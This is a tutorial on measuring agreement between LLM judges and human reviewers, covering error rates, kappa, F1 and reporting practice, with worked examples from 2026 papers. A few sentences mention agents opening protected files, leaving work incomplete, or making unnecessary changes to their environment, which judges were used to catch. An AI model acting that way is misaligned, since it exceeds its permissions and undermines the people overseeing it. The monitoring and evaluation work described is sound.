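# Measuring how well an LLM judge matches human reviewers on accept or reject decisions

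## Two kinds of error and the two rates that count them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads an item and accepts or rejects it against criteria stated in its prompt. The item may be an answer to a question, a document, a proposed code change or a training example that another model wrote. The judge replaces a human reviewer, usually because there are far too many items for people to read. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines "LLM-as-a-judge" as the use of LLMs instead of human graders and gives "autograder" as another name for it.

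LLM judges are commonly used to filter generated data. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a judge screened 4,413 synthetic records of AI agents carrying out tasks and rejected those in which, for example, the agent left the work incomplete or opened a protected file. Benchmark builders use judges to grade free-form answers that no program can mark. In content moderation, a judge decides whether a response breaks a safety policy. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such systems on Chinese-language questions and answers. A company can also use a judge to check the test outputs of a new product version, and release the version only if enough of them pass.

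Some judges return a score instead of a verdict. The filter in *DKL* (2026), for instance, rated generated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those with a 10. A fixed cut-off turns the scores into accept or reject decisions, and the judge's error rates are specific to that cut-off.

Human labels are the reference for checking all of these, because the judge stands in for human reviewers. Bavaresco (2025) observed that human judgement is the most informative evaluation for many language tasks, and that LLMs need careful validation against it before anyone uses them as evaluators. NAAIMES likewise tells evaluators to validate a judge's outputs against human judgements on a representative sample. A second model is a poor substitute for human reviewers, because two models can make the same mistake. *From Procedures to Permissions* compared its judge, GLM-5.2, with GPT-6 Sol on 100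 randomly chosen records, and the two agreed on 91%. That result indicates how much the filter depends on the choice of model, but not how often either model was right.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose that people have labelled 1,000 items and called 900 of them acceptable and 100 unacceptable. The judge then reads the same items. It accepts 40 of the 100 unacceptable ones and rejects 27 of the 900 acceptable ones. Every item falls into one of four cells:

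| | Humans: acceptable | Humans: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 873 | 40 | 913 |
| **Judge rejects** | 27 | 60 | 87 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge and the humans agree in two of the cells, which hold 873 and 60 items. The other two hold the errors, and each kind of error has its own rate:

- The **concerned rate**, C, is the share of humanly unacceptable items that the judge accepts. Here C = 40/100 = 40%.
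- The **wasted rate**, W, is the share of humanly acceptable items that the judge rejects. Here W = 27/900 = 3%.

Both names describe standard quantities, but neither is an established statistical term. An unacceptable item that the judge accepts is a cause for concern, and an acceptable item that it rejects is wasted.

A third number, the unacceptable share π, describes the items, not the judge. Also known as the base rate, it is the fraction of all items that humans call unacceptable, here 100/1,000 or 10%. Raw agreement, the figure that papers report most readily, is the share of all items on which the two verdicts match. Here it is (873 + 60)/1,000 = 93.3%, which looks reassuring even though the judge accepts 40% of the unacceptable items.

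We need both rates to describe a judge, because it is easy to bring either one to zero if the other is ignored. A judge that rejects everything has a C of 0%, because it never accepts an item the human reviewers rejected, but a W of 100%, because it rejects every item they accepted. A judge that accepts everything has a C of 100% and a W of 0%.

### One count of errors, three percentages

A paper can correctly report the 40 unacceptable items that the judge accepted as 40%, 4.4% or 4%. Each percentage divides the same count by a different total, so each measures something different.

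| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 of the 100 unacceptable items | When an unacceptable item arrives, how likely is the judge to let it through? |
| 4.4% | 40 of the 913 accepted items | How much of what the judge let through is unacceptable? |
| 4% | 40 of all 1,000 items | How often does reviewing an item end in a wrong acceptance? |

Someone choosing between two judges needs the 40%, which is C. Someone about to train a model on the filtered data cares more about the 4.4%, the share of accepted items that are unacceptable, because those items stay in the training data. The 4% helps estimate how many wrong acceptances a batch of a given size will produce.

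The second and third figures depend on π as well as on the judge. The unacceptable share of accepted items is

πC / (πC + (1 − π)(1 − W)),

which for the example is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.873), or 4.4%. Now give the same judge, with the same C and W, a batch of 1,000 items of which half are unacceptable. It accepts 200 of the 500 unacceptable items and 485 of the 500 acceptable ones, and the unacceptable share of what it accepts climbs to 29%. A small contamination figure may therefore only mean that there was little bad material to begin with.

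Wrong rejections can also be expressed as a share of three different totals. The judge rejected 27 acceptable items, which is 3% of acceptable items, 2.7% of all items, and 31% of its 87 rejections. Someone who reviews the rejected items will find that nearly a third are acceptable and may conclude that the judge is far too strict, even though it rejects only 3% of acceptable items.

The choice of denominator in published checks depends on what the check is for. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help users get around unjust rules, uses the judge's verdicts as the denominator. Two reviewers labelled 200 cases. When the judge answered "no" on whether a response showed engagement, the reviewers' consensus was also "no" 96% of the time. For harm, the figure was 100%. These rates show how far to trust a "no" from the judge, but not how often the judge marked "yes" in cases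 the reviewers would call "no". The study did find that the judge marked engagement and harm as present more often than the reviewers did.

*DKL* calculates its rate over the question-answer pairs that humans had called ill-formed. Its filter removed about 71% of them, so C is about 29%. *DKL* doesn't give the corresponding figure for well-formed pairs. Filtering shrank one dataset from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554, but W can't be calculated from these sizes because the removed pairs include both good and bad ones. The sizes do show that the filter wasn't removing 71% of all pairs at random, which would also have caught about 71% of the ill-formed ones, since it removed only 26% and 32% of the two datasets.

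### Translating from the standard names

Most papers report C and W under older names from medical testing and information retrieval. Those names depend on which class the writer treats as "positive", meaning the thing a test looks for, which may be something bad, such as a disease. The same cell of the table therefore has a different name depending on whether the writer is looking for acceptable items or violations.

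| Quantity | In the example | Name if "acceptable" is positive | Name if "unacceptable" is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: unacceptable items that the judge accepts | 40% | false-positive rate | false-negative rate |
| W: acceptable items that the judge rejects | 3% | false-negative rate | false-positive rate |
| 1 − C: unacceptable items that the judge rejects | 60% | specificity | sensitivity, recall |
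| 1 − W: acceptable items that the judge accepts | 97% | sensitivity, recall | specificity |
| Accepted items that humans call acceptable | 95.6% | precision | negative predictive value |
| Rejected items that humans call unacceptable | 69.0% | negative predictive value | precision |

The first four rows divide by counts of human labels, and the last two divide by counts of the judge's verdicts. So precision is never the complement of C or W, whichever class is treated as positive.

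Many safety papers make "unacceptable" the positive class because they think of the judge as a detector. Yang and colleagues report "unsafe-response recall", which is 1 − C, and a "safe-response false positive rate", which is W. A low false positive rate here means that the judge seldom flags safe material, but a reader used to treating "acceptable" as the positive class will take it as evidence that little unsafe material gets through. Yang and colleagues' reference labels come from a vote among several models, with experts auditing some of them, so these rates do not measure agreement with people alone.

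Even "recall" is ambiguous unless the positive class is stated. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, checked a judge of merge resolutions, which are proposed ways of combining two programmers' clashing edits to the same code. Among 292 human-labelled cases, the judge correctly accepted 117, correctly rejected 111, wrongly rejected 64 and wrongly accepted none. With "acceptable" as the positive class, Shen reports this as 100% precision and 64.6% recall. In the terms used here, C is 0 out of 111 and W is 64 out of 181, or 35%. Shen calls a wrong acceptance a "false accept", which is clearer than "false positive" because it does not depend on which class is called positive. The zero applies only to that sample, however. When the same judge later graded resolutions written by LLMs, it accepted four of the five that failed an automatic check for structurally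 valid code.

Recall has the opposite meaning in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), where the judge looks for hallucinations in code, such as a call to a function that does not exist. On 138 human-labelled responses, the judge has a recall of 93% and a precision of 89%. Recall here is 1 − C, so C is about 7%. Subtracting the precision from 1 gives 11%, which is the share of the judge's hallucination verdicts that the human labels contradict and is not the same as W.

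We can still calculate W, because the paper also reports that the judge and humans both found a hallucination in 42 responses. Since recall was 93%, humans found about 45 hallucinations in total, and since precision was 0.89, the judge flagged about 47. The judge therefore missed about 3 and wrongly flagged about 5. Humans found no hallucination in 93 responses, so W is about 5/93, or 5%. The 8 disagreements also fit the paper's reported 94% agreement. You can often do similar calculations when a paper gives two rates and one count.

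Raw error counts need the same care as the names, because the ratio between two counts can be quite different from the ratio of C to W. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, treats violations as positive. It finds that Grok, Gemini and Fanar, three of the judges it discusses, produce more false negatives (missed violations) than false positives (compliant responses wrongly flagged). For Fanar, the imbalance was about fourteen to one under one of the prompts. ChatGPT produced more false positives than false negatives. The fourteen-to-one figure is a ratio of counts, so it doesn't give the ratio of C to W. In the running example, the counts of the two kinds of error are 40 and 27, or about 1.5 to 1, while C is thirteen times W. The two ratios differ because acceptable items outnumber unacceptable ones nine to one.

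### Reading two published tables

Two papers from 2026 report all four cells, so readers can compute everything above. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of questions about South Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o judged each answer, marking it 1 or 0 by comparing it with the National Fire Agency's official reply. To check the judge, two of the researchers independently rated answers that GPT-4o itself had written.

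Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used GPT-5 mini as a judge to label training data for a detector of factual errors. They tested the judge on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark with human labels for correct and incorrect answers. In both papers, a correct answer counts as acceptable and an incorrect one as unacceptable.

| | Running example | Chae and colleagues | Fujikawa and Sato |
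|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, accepted | 873 | 61.2% | 897 |
| Unacceptable, accepted | 40 | 0.9% | 4 |
| Acceptable, rejected | 27 | 10.8% | 83 |
| Unacceptable, rejected | 60 | 27.1% | 869 |
| π | 10% | 28.0% | 47.1% |
| Raw agreement | 93.3% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| **C** | **40%** | **3.2%** | **0.46%** |
| **W** | **3%** | **15.0%** | **8.5%** |
| Unacceptable share of accepted items | 4.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

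The fire-safety judge has the lowest agreement of the three, yet it accepts only about 3% of wrong answers (0.9/28.0). Nearly all its errors are wrong rejections, and it rejects 15% of the answers that people consider correct (10.8/72.0). Chae and colleagues describe it as stricter than the human raters and attribute many of the wrong rejections to short official replies, because the judge tended to mark down answers that contained more detail than the reply. The estimate of C may be imprecise because it rests on a cell with 0.9% of the items, and the table doesn't give the number of answers in that cell.

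The same paper's appendix calls the 10.8% a "False Negative (FN) rate". Wrongly rejected answers are false negatives when "correct" is the positive class, but 10.8% is their share of all items. The false-negative rate is usually their share of the correct answers only, which is 15% here.

Fujikawa and Sato also report a false-negative rate, of 0.46%, but it measures the opposite error because they make "incorrect" the positive class. The judge passed 4 of the 873 answers that humans had labelled incorrect, so this rate is C. Their false-positive rate of 8.47% is W, since the judge rejected 83 of the 980 correct answers. The 10.8% and 0.46% figures are not comparable, even though both papers use the term "false negative". The first is the share of all answers that were good but rejected, and the second is the share of bad answers that were accepted.

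The published rates for the TruthfulQA check describe a two-prompt procedure that discards some answers. Whenever the judge called an answer wrong, the researchers prompted the model again to reconsider from its own knowledge, and they discarded the answer if the model now called it correct. This removed 147 of the 2,000 sampled answers, leaving 1,853. With the first prompt alone, all 147 would count as rejections, and the wasted rate W would fall between 8.5%, if humans had labelled all of them incorrect, and about 20% (230 out of 1,127), if humans had labelled all of them correct.

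## Why a high agreement percentage can hide a poor judge

Raw agreement is a single percentage that depends on how often the judge wrongly accepts, how often it wrongly rejects, and what share of the items is unacceptable. When unacceptable items are rare, that share can affect the percentage more than the judge's quality does.

### Agreement is a weighted average

A judge agrees with the human labels when it rejects an unacceptable item or accepts an acceptable one. It rejects a share 1 − C of the unacceptable items, which make up a share π of the total. It accepts a share 1 − W of the acceptable items, which make up the remaining 1 − π. So

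raw agreement = π(1 − C) + (1 − π)(1 − W).

In the running example, agreement is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.97, or 93.3%. The judge's performance on unacceptable items has a weight of only 0.1. If it had caught all 100 of them instead of 60, agreement would have risen by four points. When half the items are unacceptable, the same judge's agreement drops to 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.97, or 78.5%.

For a judge that accepts everything, the formula reduces to 1 − π, so that judge scores 90% on the original batch without reading any items. The judge in the running example scores 3.3 points higher because it makes 60 correct rejections and 27 wrong ones, a net gain of 33 items in 1,000. A judge that makes more wrong rejections than correct ones scores below the accept-everything judge, however many unacceptable items it catches.

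Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a real case from safety evaluation, with 83 violations among 1,000 items. One judge missed 20 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable items. Another missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. The first judge agreed with the reference labels on 84.7% of items and the second on 89.5%, even though the second missed nearly twice as many violations. A judge that accepted every item would have had 91.7% agreement, higher than both.

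If a paper gives only agreement and π, we can still calculate an upper limit for each error rate. C is highest when every disagreement is a wrong acceptance, which makes it (1 − agreement)/π. With 93.3% agreement and a π of 10%, that limit is 67%. W is highest when every disagreement is a wrong rejection, which gives a limit of 0.067/0.9, or 7.4%. High agreement on a batch with few unacceptable items therefore guarantees a low W but barely limits C.

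Accept-everything judges occur in practice. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. An LLM judge scored its test conversations, and an automatic gate passed or failed each one. In one batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The LLM wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use the LLM's scores. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. Checking the LLM's notes would not have revealed that the gate was passing everything, so human labels should be compared with the verdicts that take effect.

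### Fourteen judges that approved most bad feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a less extreme form of the same problem in LLMs. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14 as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the 5,973 feedback items from six of the models and called 453 invalid, so π is 7.6%.

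Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid items but typically under 25% of the invalid ones, so W was below 4% and C was above 75%. A judge with a W of exactly 4% and a C of exactly 75% would agree with the experts on 90.6% of these items, which is less than the 92.4% it would get by accepting everything. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the research group's own summary, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

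Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, caught 53.5% of the invalid items, the most of any judge, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones, the fewest. Its agreement under the formula is 81.5%, nine points below that of the hypothetical judge that misses three quarters of the invalid items. Someone choosing by agreement would pick the more lenient judge without knowing it was more lenient.

Combining the judges did not solve the problem. A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid items, and more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

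These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to current judges, but agreement can still hide large changes in newer ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares prompts for judges that include Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Accuracy barely changed, from 96.6% with the basic prompt to 96.0% with the longest one, but the paper's "leniency" percentage fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. The way this percentage combines across subsets of the benchmark implies that it is the share of errors that were lenient. If so, lenient errors fell from about 330 to 249, and strict errors tripled from about 76 to 226.

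### Cohen's kappa

The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It rescales agreement to allow for the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the humans each kept their own acceptance rate but decided without regard to the item. In the running example, humans accept 90% of items and the judge accepts 91.3%. By chance, both would accept 0.9 × 0.913 = 82.17% of items and both would reject 0.1 × 0.087 = 0.87%, so pₑ is 83.04%. Kappa is (0.9330 − 0.8304)/(1 − 0.8304), or about 0.60.

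Kappa correctly gives the accept-everything judge a score of 0, because its raw agreement and chance agreement are both 90%. But kappa doesn't measure how often a judge accepts unacceptable items. A kappa of 0.60 is at the top of the "moderate" band on the widely used Landis and Koch scale. Neither the number nor the label shows that the judge with this score accepts 40% of unacceptable items.

To see what kappa depends on, we can rewrite it in terms of the error rates. Let q be the share of all items that the judge accepts. Then

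κ = 2π(1 − π)(1 − C − W) / (πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)).

When half the items are unacceptable, this simplifies to κ = 1 − C − W. Kappa then depends only on the sum of the two error rates, so it cannot show which kind of error the judge makes.

Suppose we test two judges on 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable items. The lenient judge accepts 40 of the unacceptable items and makes no other errors. The strict judge rejects 40 of the acceptable items and makes no other errors. Both have 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.6. The difference becomes obvious when they review 1,000 items of which 10% are unacceptable:

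| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 0% |
| W | 0% | 40% |
| **Test with 100 items per class** | | |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **1,000 items, 10% unacceptable** | | |
| Unacceptable items accepted | 40 | 0 |
| Acceptable items rejected | 0 | 360 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 64% |
| Kappa | 0.73 | 0.23 |

The strict judge discards 360 good items, while the lenient one passes 40 bad ones. Which is worse depends on how the judge is used, and agreement and kappa alone don't show this difference on the balanced test. On the second batch, kappa is much higher for the lenient judge, but only because acceptable items are common there.

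Kappa does not show the direction of error in unbalanced samples either. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out that kappa stays the same if the two error counts trade places. The fire-safety judge of Chae and colleagues wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, which gives a kappa of 0.74. Swapping the two figures leaves kappa at 0.74 but raises C from 3.2% to 28.5% and lowers W from 15% to 1.4%.

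### The kappa paradox

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described how kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) works through several examples, each with two raters and 100 items. The table below treats one rater as the human reference and the other as the judge, so that C and W can be added.

| Both accept | Only human accepts | Only judge accepts | Both reject | Agreement | Kappa | C | W |
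|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 | 12% | 18% |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 | 50% | 11% |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 100% | 5% |

The low kappas look less paradoxical given C. The judge with a kappa of 0.32 accepts half of the unacceptable items, and the judge with a kappa of −0.05 accepts all of them. Kappa reflects these errors, which the agreement percentage hides.

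More seriously, kappa changes even when the judge's error rates stay the same. The next table keeps C at 40% and W at 3%, as in the running example, and varies only the unacceptable share.

| π | Raw agreement | Agreement from accepting everything | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.6% | 99% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 93.3% | 90% | 0.60 |
| 30% | 85.9% | 70% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 78.5% | 50% | 0.57 |

Kappa changes much less than agreement as the share of unacceptable items goes from 10% to 50%. At 1%, kappa drops sharply, because even a judge that wrongly rejects only 3% of acceptable items makes about 30 wrong rejections for every 6 correct ones. A kappa of 0.25 may therefore mean that the judge is poor or that unacceptable items are rare.

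The unacceptable share can vary widely within a single project. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to look for coding agents that made unnecessary changes to their computing environment. In code-generation tasks, the judge flagged at most 0.5% of runs by smolagents and 9.8% of runs by Claude Code. If the true rates differ as much, a judge with the same C and W on both systems would have very different kappas.

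One group of cases can have higher agreement but lower kappa than another. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automated classifiers of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. The classifiers agreed on 82.3% of cases in one group, with a kappa of 0.35, and on 80.8% in another, with a kappa of 0.42.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that, for the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher when the two raters' acceptance rates are further apart. Shankar and Bangdiwala show this with two tables of 100 items each. In both tables, the raters agree on 60% of the items and one rater accepts 60. If the other rater accepts 70, kappa is 0.13. If the other rater accepts only 30, kappa rises to 0.26 because chance agreement falls from 54% to 46%.

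Statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa that stay high when one class dominates. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 2 × raw agreement − 1. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two acceptance frequencies. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports both alongside raw agreement and leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced.

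For accept or reject decisions, these replacements for kappa can again give a poor judge a high score. On the running batch, the accept-everything judge has a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89, but a kappa of 0. Cicchetti and Feinstein instead proposed reporting two figures, one for agreement on positive decisions and one for agreement on negative decisions. Reporting C and W follows the same principle.

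### F1, phi and the coefficients that duplicate it

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of the table's cells, it is

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives do not appear in the formula. If "acceptable" is the positive class, the missing cell is the one that counts correct rejections.

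In the running example, F1 is 2 × 873/(2 × 873 + 40 + 27), or 0.96. If we delete the 60 unacceptable items that the judge correctly rejected, the judge has accepted every unacceptable item left in the sample, so C is 100%, but F1 is still 0.96. With "unacceptable" as the positive class, F1 for the original table is 0.64. An F1 score therefore means little unless the paper states the positive class. When that class is "acceptable", the accept-everything judge scores 0.95.

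Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed how 24 papers on LLM judges and evaluators report agreement. The choice of metric mostly depended on the type of output, such as a graded score, a preference between two answers or a yes-or-no verdict. The papers rarely explained how they handled ties, invalid outputs or abstentions. Only three of the 24 are tagged "binary" in the survey, so these papers offer few examples of how to report agreement on accept or reject decisions.

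On binary data, Rao and Callison-Burch show that five common coefficients are always equal: Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ-b, phi (φ) and the Matthews correlation coefficient. The only condition is that both sides use both verdicts at least once. All five equal

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TN is the count of true negatives. For the running example φ is 0.61.

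Pearson's r reduces to this formula when we code the verdicts as 0 and 1, and the Matthews coefficient is another name for the same quantity. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. With only two possible verdicts, each item gets one of two average ranks, so ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers and leaves the correlation unchanged.

Kendall's τ-b compares pairs of items. A pair counts towards agreement if the humans and the judge all accept one item and all reject the other, as 873 × 60 pairs do in the example. A pair counts against agreement if the humans accept only one item and the judge accepts only the other, as 40 × 27 pairs do. The difference between these products is the numerator of φ, and the correction for ties gives the denominator.

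A paper that lists several of these coefficients for binary verdicts therefore repeats one result, even though the coefficients look like independent confirmation. The surveyed papers that gave several correlations did so mostly for graded scores, where the coefficients can differ.

Kappa has the same top line as φ, apart from a factor of 2, but a different denominator. Let A be the share of items humans accept times the share the judge rejects, and let B be the share the judge accepts times the share humans reject. Then

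κ/φ = 2√(AB)/(A + B).

This ratio is 1 when the judge and the humans accept the same share of items, and smaller otherwise. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the gap between kappa and φ measures how much the judge's acceptance rate differs from the humans'.

In practice, the gap between φ and kappa is a weak signal of a difference in acceptance rates. Chae and colleagues' judge marked 62.1% of answers correct and the human raters marked 72.0% correct, yet φ (0.76) and kappa (0.74) differed by only 0.02. Comparing the two acceptance rates directly is easier and also shows whether the judge is more lenient or stricter than the humans. Equal rates do not mean that the judge is accurate, because 40 wrong acceptances and 40 wrong rejections, for example, would cancel out.

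### An audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, in which a judge compares two answers, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They recommend using a chance-corrected measure as the headline figure.

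The 33-to-41-point gap should not be applied to accept or reject decisions, because MT-Bench allows three outcomes (either answer can win, or the two can tie). Chance correction also doesn't explain the whole gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Their kappa is much lower, probably because it includes items that humans called a tie, while their raw agreement leaves those items out.

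RewardBench is closer to a binary decision because one of two answers is the preferred one. The average gap between agreement and kappa there was about 10 points. Most of that gap follows from how kappa is calculated. With two equally common classes, kappa is twice the agreement minus 1, so the gap equals the disagreement rate. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had 94.3% agreement, so we would predict a kappa of 0.89, and the reported value is 0.88.

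*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and links the gap between them to one rating category being dominant. By the same arithmetic, we would expect a kappa of 0.60 with two categories even if neither was dominant.

Kappa depends on the mix of correct labels, and RewardBench is an extreme case. Its standard loader for this kind of test always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label is always "A". Observed and chance agreement are then identical, and kappa is 0 for every judge. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

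In the audit, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. For someone choosing a judge, a public benchmark ranking is therefore a poor substitute for checking the judge on the items it will review.

### When kappa is the right measure

Kappa is most useful when neither side is the reference. If two human reviewers disagree about an item, we cannot say which one is wrong, so C and W have no meaning. Kappa still applies because it treats the two reviewers alike. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity, while agreement between raters without one is called reliability.

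The kappa between human raters also gives a benchmark for the judge. In Chae and colleagues' study, the two human raters agreed with each other more (kappa 0.88) than the judge agreed with the human labels (0.74, by our calculation). This comparison only works if both kappas come from sets of items with similar shares of unacceptable ones.

Agreement between human reviewers can also be low. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and one clinician agreed on 47 of 50 items, with a kappa of 0.88, but two independent clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47. The paper attributes part of the low kappa to one class being common, although AC1, which is less sensitive to class imbalance, was only slightly higher at 0.50.

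The argument for kappa is weaker when there are reference labels. Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known, because the goal is then to measure the judge's accuracy rather than the consistency between two raters. Human labels can be wrong, but calculating C and W already means treating them as the standard.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes two further criticisms of kappa. Two raters may both accept most items because they correctly recognise that most are good, but their kappa score doesn't reflect this expertise. Kappa's chance correction also assumes that raters always guess, which real reviewers don't do.

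Many researchers still choose kappa because it seems to handle unbalanced classes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) gives this reason for preferring it to F1 when checking judges of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa does use all four cells, unlike F1. Against the human consensus, kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. For individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. But if replies break some criteria much more often than others, part of that range may come from the difference in frequency and not from the judges.

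### What to report

A report on a judge should begin with the counts in all four cells, so that readers can calculate every measure in this section. It should then state π, the error rates C and W with their confidence intervals, and the number of items on which the judge gave no verdict. For the running example, this could read: "Humans accepted 900 of 1,000 items and rejected 100 (π = 10%). The judge wrongly accepted 40 items (C = 40%) and wrongly rejected 27 (W = 3%)."

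Rao and Callison-Burch also ask for the full table, or at least precision and recall, because a judge's strictness or leniency is often the most actionable finding.

One summary coefficient can follow if it has a clear purpose. Kappa is suitable for comparing the judge's agreement with human reviewers to the agreement between two human reviewers. Balanced accuracy, the mean of 1 − C and 1 − W, is better for comparing judges across samples with different values of π.

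The report should also say whether π reflects the items the judge will review in practice or was set by how the sample was chosen. If a test set has equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable items, its agreement and kappa apply only to that mix. If C and W stay the same on incoming items, readers can calculate the agreement and kappa to expect in use by putting the real π into the two formulas above.

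## Collecting human labels that can serve as a reference

C and W count every difference between the judge's verdict and the human reference label as the judge's error. If the label is wrong, a correct verdict is counted as an error, and a wrong verdict is not because it matches the label. How often labels are wrong depends on what the reviewers have to decide, who they are, how many read each item, and whether they know the judge's verdict.

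### Wording the question

Reviewers and judge should answer the same question using the same criteria, because otherwise differences between them may come from the instructions. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the human raters used the exact prompt that the LLM received. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, gave its two reviewers the judge's rubric, which breaks each answer into yes-or-no criteria. On 200 of these yes-or-no decisions, the reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. The judge agreed with one reviewer 89.5% of the time and with the other 87.0%, and its most common error was marking a criterion as met when the humans had not.

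People agree more on whether something is wrong than on what is wrong. *How2Everything* (2026) had annotators look for critical failures in written how-to procedures and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.59 for whether a procedure contained a failure, but 0.31 when the annotators also had to agree on where the first failure occurred. Alpha was 0.27 during initial training and pilot studies.

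Finer categories also lower agreement between people and a judge. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the judge matched the human labels on 94% of outcomes but on only 67% of the finer labels for how a response had hallucinated. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used four categories for what happened to a model's claim after a user disagreed with it. Even on items where both human annotators chose the same category, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories into "keep" and "drop" raised the figure to 85.2%. Reviewers can still give a reason on the labelling form, but C and W should be calculated from the accept or reject verdict alone.

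Reviewers can give the accept or reject verdict directly, or a rule can derive it from their marks on several criteria. Using criteria makes it easier to see why the judge and the humans differ, but errors on individual criteria accumulate. Suppose an item must meet ten criteria, and a reviewer wrongly fails each one 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, the reviewer will reject 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of the items that meet all ten. Asking reviewers to confirm the overall verdict after they have marked the criteria will catch some of these wrong rejections.

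### One expert or several reviewers

A single expert is the natural choice when the right verdict depends on knowledge that most people lack. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), individual annotators checking medical text missed many of the errors that later adjudication confirmed. When the reference included only the sections on which the annotators agreed, the LLM judge looked "unworkably prone to false alarms". Adding verdicts from medical experts or fact checkers changed this result substantially, because some of the judge's supposedly wrong rejections were errors that the annotators had overlooked. The original labels had therefore inflated W. More annotators of the same kind would not have solved this, since a majority vote preserves any mistake that most of the voters make.

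When a single expert labels each item, that person's threshold becomes the standard. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labelled the same 49 claims, agreed on 87.8%, and then labelled separate samples. Three LLM judges agreed with the second annotator on 90% to 95% of claims, but with the first on only 80% to 90%. Differences between the samples may explain part of this gap. But one judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the first annotator considered supported, and the researchers attribute this to the judge's stricter reading of borderline cases. With one label per item, we can't tell whether a disagreement comes from a lenient annotator or a strict judge.

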